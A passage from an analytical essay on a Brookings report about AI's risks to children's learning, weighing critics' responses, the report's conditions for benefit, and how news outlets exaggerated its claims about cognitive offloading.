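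Burns and colleagues ask little of any one group. Each is asked to advance at least one recommendation in three years, though the brief adds "and preferably several". A government could meet the request by helping poorer schools pay for AI, the eighth recommendation, without doing anything about offloading.

Stephen Fitzpatrick, the high school teacher who writes fitzyhistory, finds this far too timid after such a serious warning, and he calls three years "an eternity" at AI's current pace. His main objection is that American schools have resisted this kind of reform for over a century. Teachers still set work, students do it alone and teachers mark it. Burns and colleagues agree that schools have hardly changed but write that AI should not drive educational change, and Fitzpatrick asks what else could.

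The brief offers a partial answer. It says AI gives schools "a strong motivation" to reform, so its statement that AI shouldn't drive change probably means that AI shouldn't decide what schools are for. It also proposes funding national and international programmes through which education systems can learn from one another. But such programmes spread ideas, and Fitzpatrick thinks schools lack leadership, money and outside pressure rather than ideas.

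Schools can change quickly when the change is simple. New York State approved a statewide ban on phones in schools in the summer of 2025, according to Tech Brew's *AI can't be your tutor*. But a phone ban leaves lessons and grading much as they were, so it isn't a good precedent for rethinking what schools reward. The Mutantfrog author's move to in-class essays is a more encouraging example, because one teacher can make that change within a term without waiting for the school system to change.

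### Whether the benefits could win out

Burns and colleagues do say when they would expect AI to do more good than harm. In the Chinese summary, they set out four conditions:

- Developers build tools ethically and on the science of learning.
- Schools and families work together to make sure that AI supports children's development.
- The tools follow sound teaching methods and help maintain relationships between people.
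- Teachers and students understand both the benefits and the risks.

They think AI could improve education with little risk to students if all four conditions hold at once. They don't estimate how likely that is, which seems to be the judgement Penuel found lacking. A premortem isn't designed to provide that estimate, but they could have said whether some benefits depend on fewer conditions than others. In the Tutor CoPilot trial, for example, students gained when their tutors received suggestions from AI, with no new partnership between schools and families.

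Fitzpatrick is more pessimistic than the report, writing that AI's benefits in education "remain theoretical" while its harms are concrete and immediate. But the gains in the Sierra Leone and Nigeria trials were real, even if AI was only partly responsible for them. Much of the evidence that AI is harming children's thinking consists of testimony and of tests taken soon after a lesson.

Other writers think such fears go too far. Education Futures' *Is AI making us cognitively lazy*, a general article that doesn't respond to Brookings, argues that research doesn't support claims that technology has caused broad declines in memory or intelligence. People who expect a computer to store a fact tend to remember where to find it instead of the fact itself. Offloading can help, since students who save their notes can give more attention to the next topic and often learn it better.

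This is a good argument against saying that offloading makes people less intelligent in general, but it is less convincing as a reply to the Brookings concern about children. A student has to take notes before saving them, but can get an essay from a chatbot without ever having practised writing one. Winthrop later chose the term "stunting" to describe this difference.

### How the press changed the wording

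When news outlets cut the long report to a few hundred words, they made some of its claims stronger or changed their meaning. The examples below come from Tech Brew, GBH, Roytburg's *Teachers decry AI as brain-rotting junk food for kids* (2026), and Futurism's *New Study Finds AI in Schools Is Undermining Kids’ Social and Intellectual Development*.

| What Brookings or its participants said | What the press wrote | What changed |
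|---|---|---|
| A "positive feedback loop" | GBH: "a kind of doom loop of AI dependence" | The loop now sounds inescapable |
| Participants view the path to "cognitive decline" as "a straightforward progression" | Roytburg: "a measurable decline in critical thinking skills" | A belief became a measurement |
| One expert called AI the "fast food of education" | Fortune's headline: teachers call AI "brain-rotting junk food" | The speaker changed, and so did the insult |
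| Teachers said students couldn't recall work they had handed in | Futurism: students can forget things they had learned in class | Never learning something became losing it |
| Schools should decide when to use AI and when not to | Tech Brew: "It's probably wise to keep AI out of classrooms" | Advice to choose became advice against all use |

The first two rows come from the same passage of the report, which Winthrop reproduced in her commentary for Brookings. The words "doom loop" aren't in it. They fairly summarize what the participants feared, but "doom" implies there is no way out, and the authors think there is one. GBH did tell its audience that the report calls the damage "fixable" and that the authors lacked long-term data, so people who read past the phrase got a more balanced account.

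"Measurable" is harder to defend. The passage contains no measurements, and it puts "cognitive decline" in quotation marks. In May, four months after Roytburg's article, Winthrop was still asking whether existing tests could detect the harm she feared. The new version of the article that Fortune ran on 24 February made a small improvement by changing a claim that human essays add "two to eight times more" unique ideas to "two to eight times as many", but Roytburg kept "measurable decline".

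Roytburg's article is also inconsistent about how certain the harm is. Near the beginning, she writes that the report argues AI is causing a "great unwiring" of students' brains, but later she describes this unwiring as something that experts fear.

Some outlets borrowed these phrases from others. Tech Brew took "doom loop" from NPR, which produced the story that GBH carried, and credited NPR. It also suggested that adults are unlikely to be immune if AI weakens young brains. That may be true, but Burns and colleagues argue that professionals differ from students because they have already learned the skills they hand over.

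Futurism reported that "65 percent of students surveyed" were concerned about cognitive decline. The figure is based on only 68 students, and the researchers interviewed people instead of giving a large sample a standard questionnaire. Burns and colleagues give the number of students below their chart. The Futurism article mentions only the 505 participants, one paragraph earlier, so its readers might imagine a much larger group of students.

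Fitzpatrick is a careful reader, but he lists the report's last four recommendations under titles that don't match those on the Brookings web page. One of his is "Support Emotional Well-being and Social Connection in an AI World", while the twelfth on the Brookings list is about helping families manage children's AI use at home. His percentages from the risk chart are also worth checking against the original.

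Brookings is partly responsible for the more dramatic coverage, because it made strong statements itself. GBH quotes the report as calling the damage that AI has already done "daunting". Audacy's *Study: AI basically makes kids dumber* accurately quotes the sentence about "atrophying students' learning" from the Brookings commentary. Audacy then adds that AI "has the potential" to make people dumber, which is more cautious than its headline. But Brookings had claimed only that students were learning less from schoolwork, not that they were becoming less intelligent.
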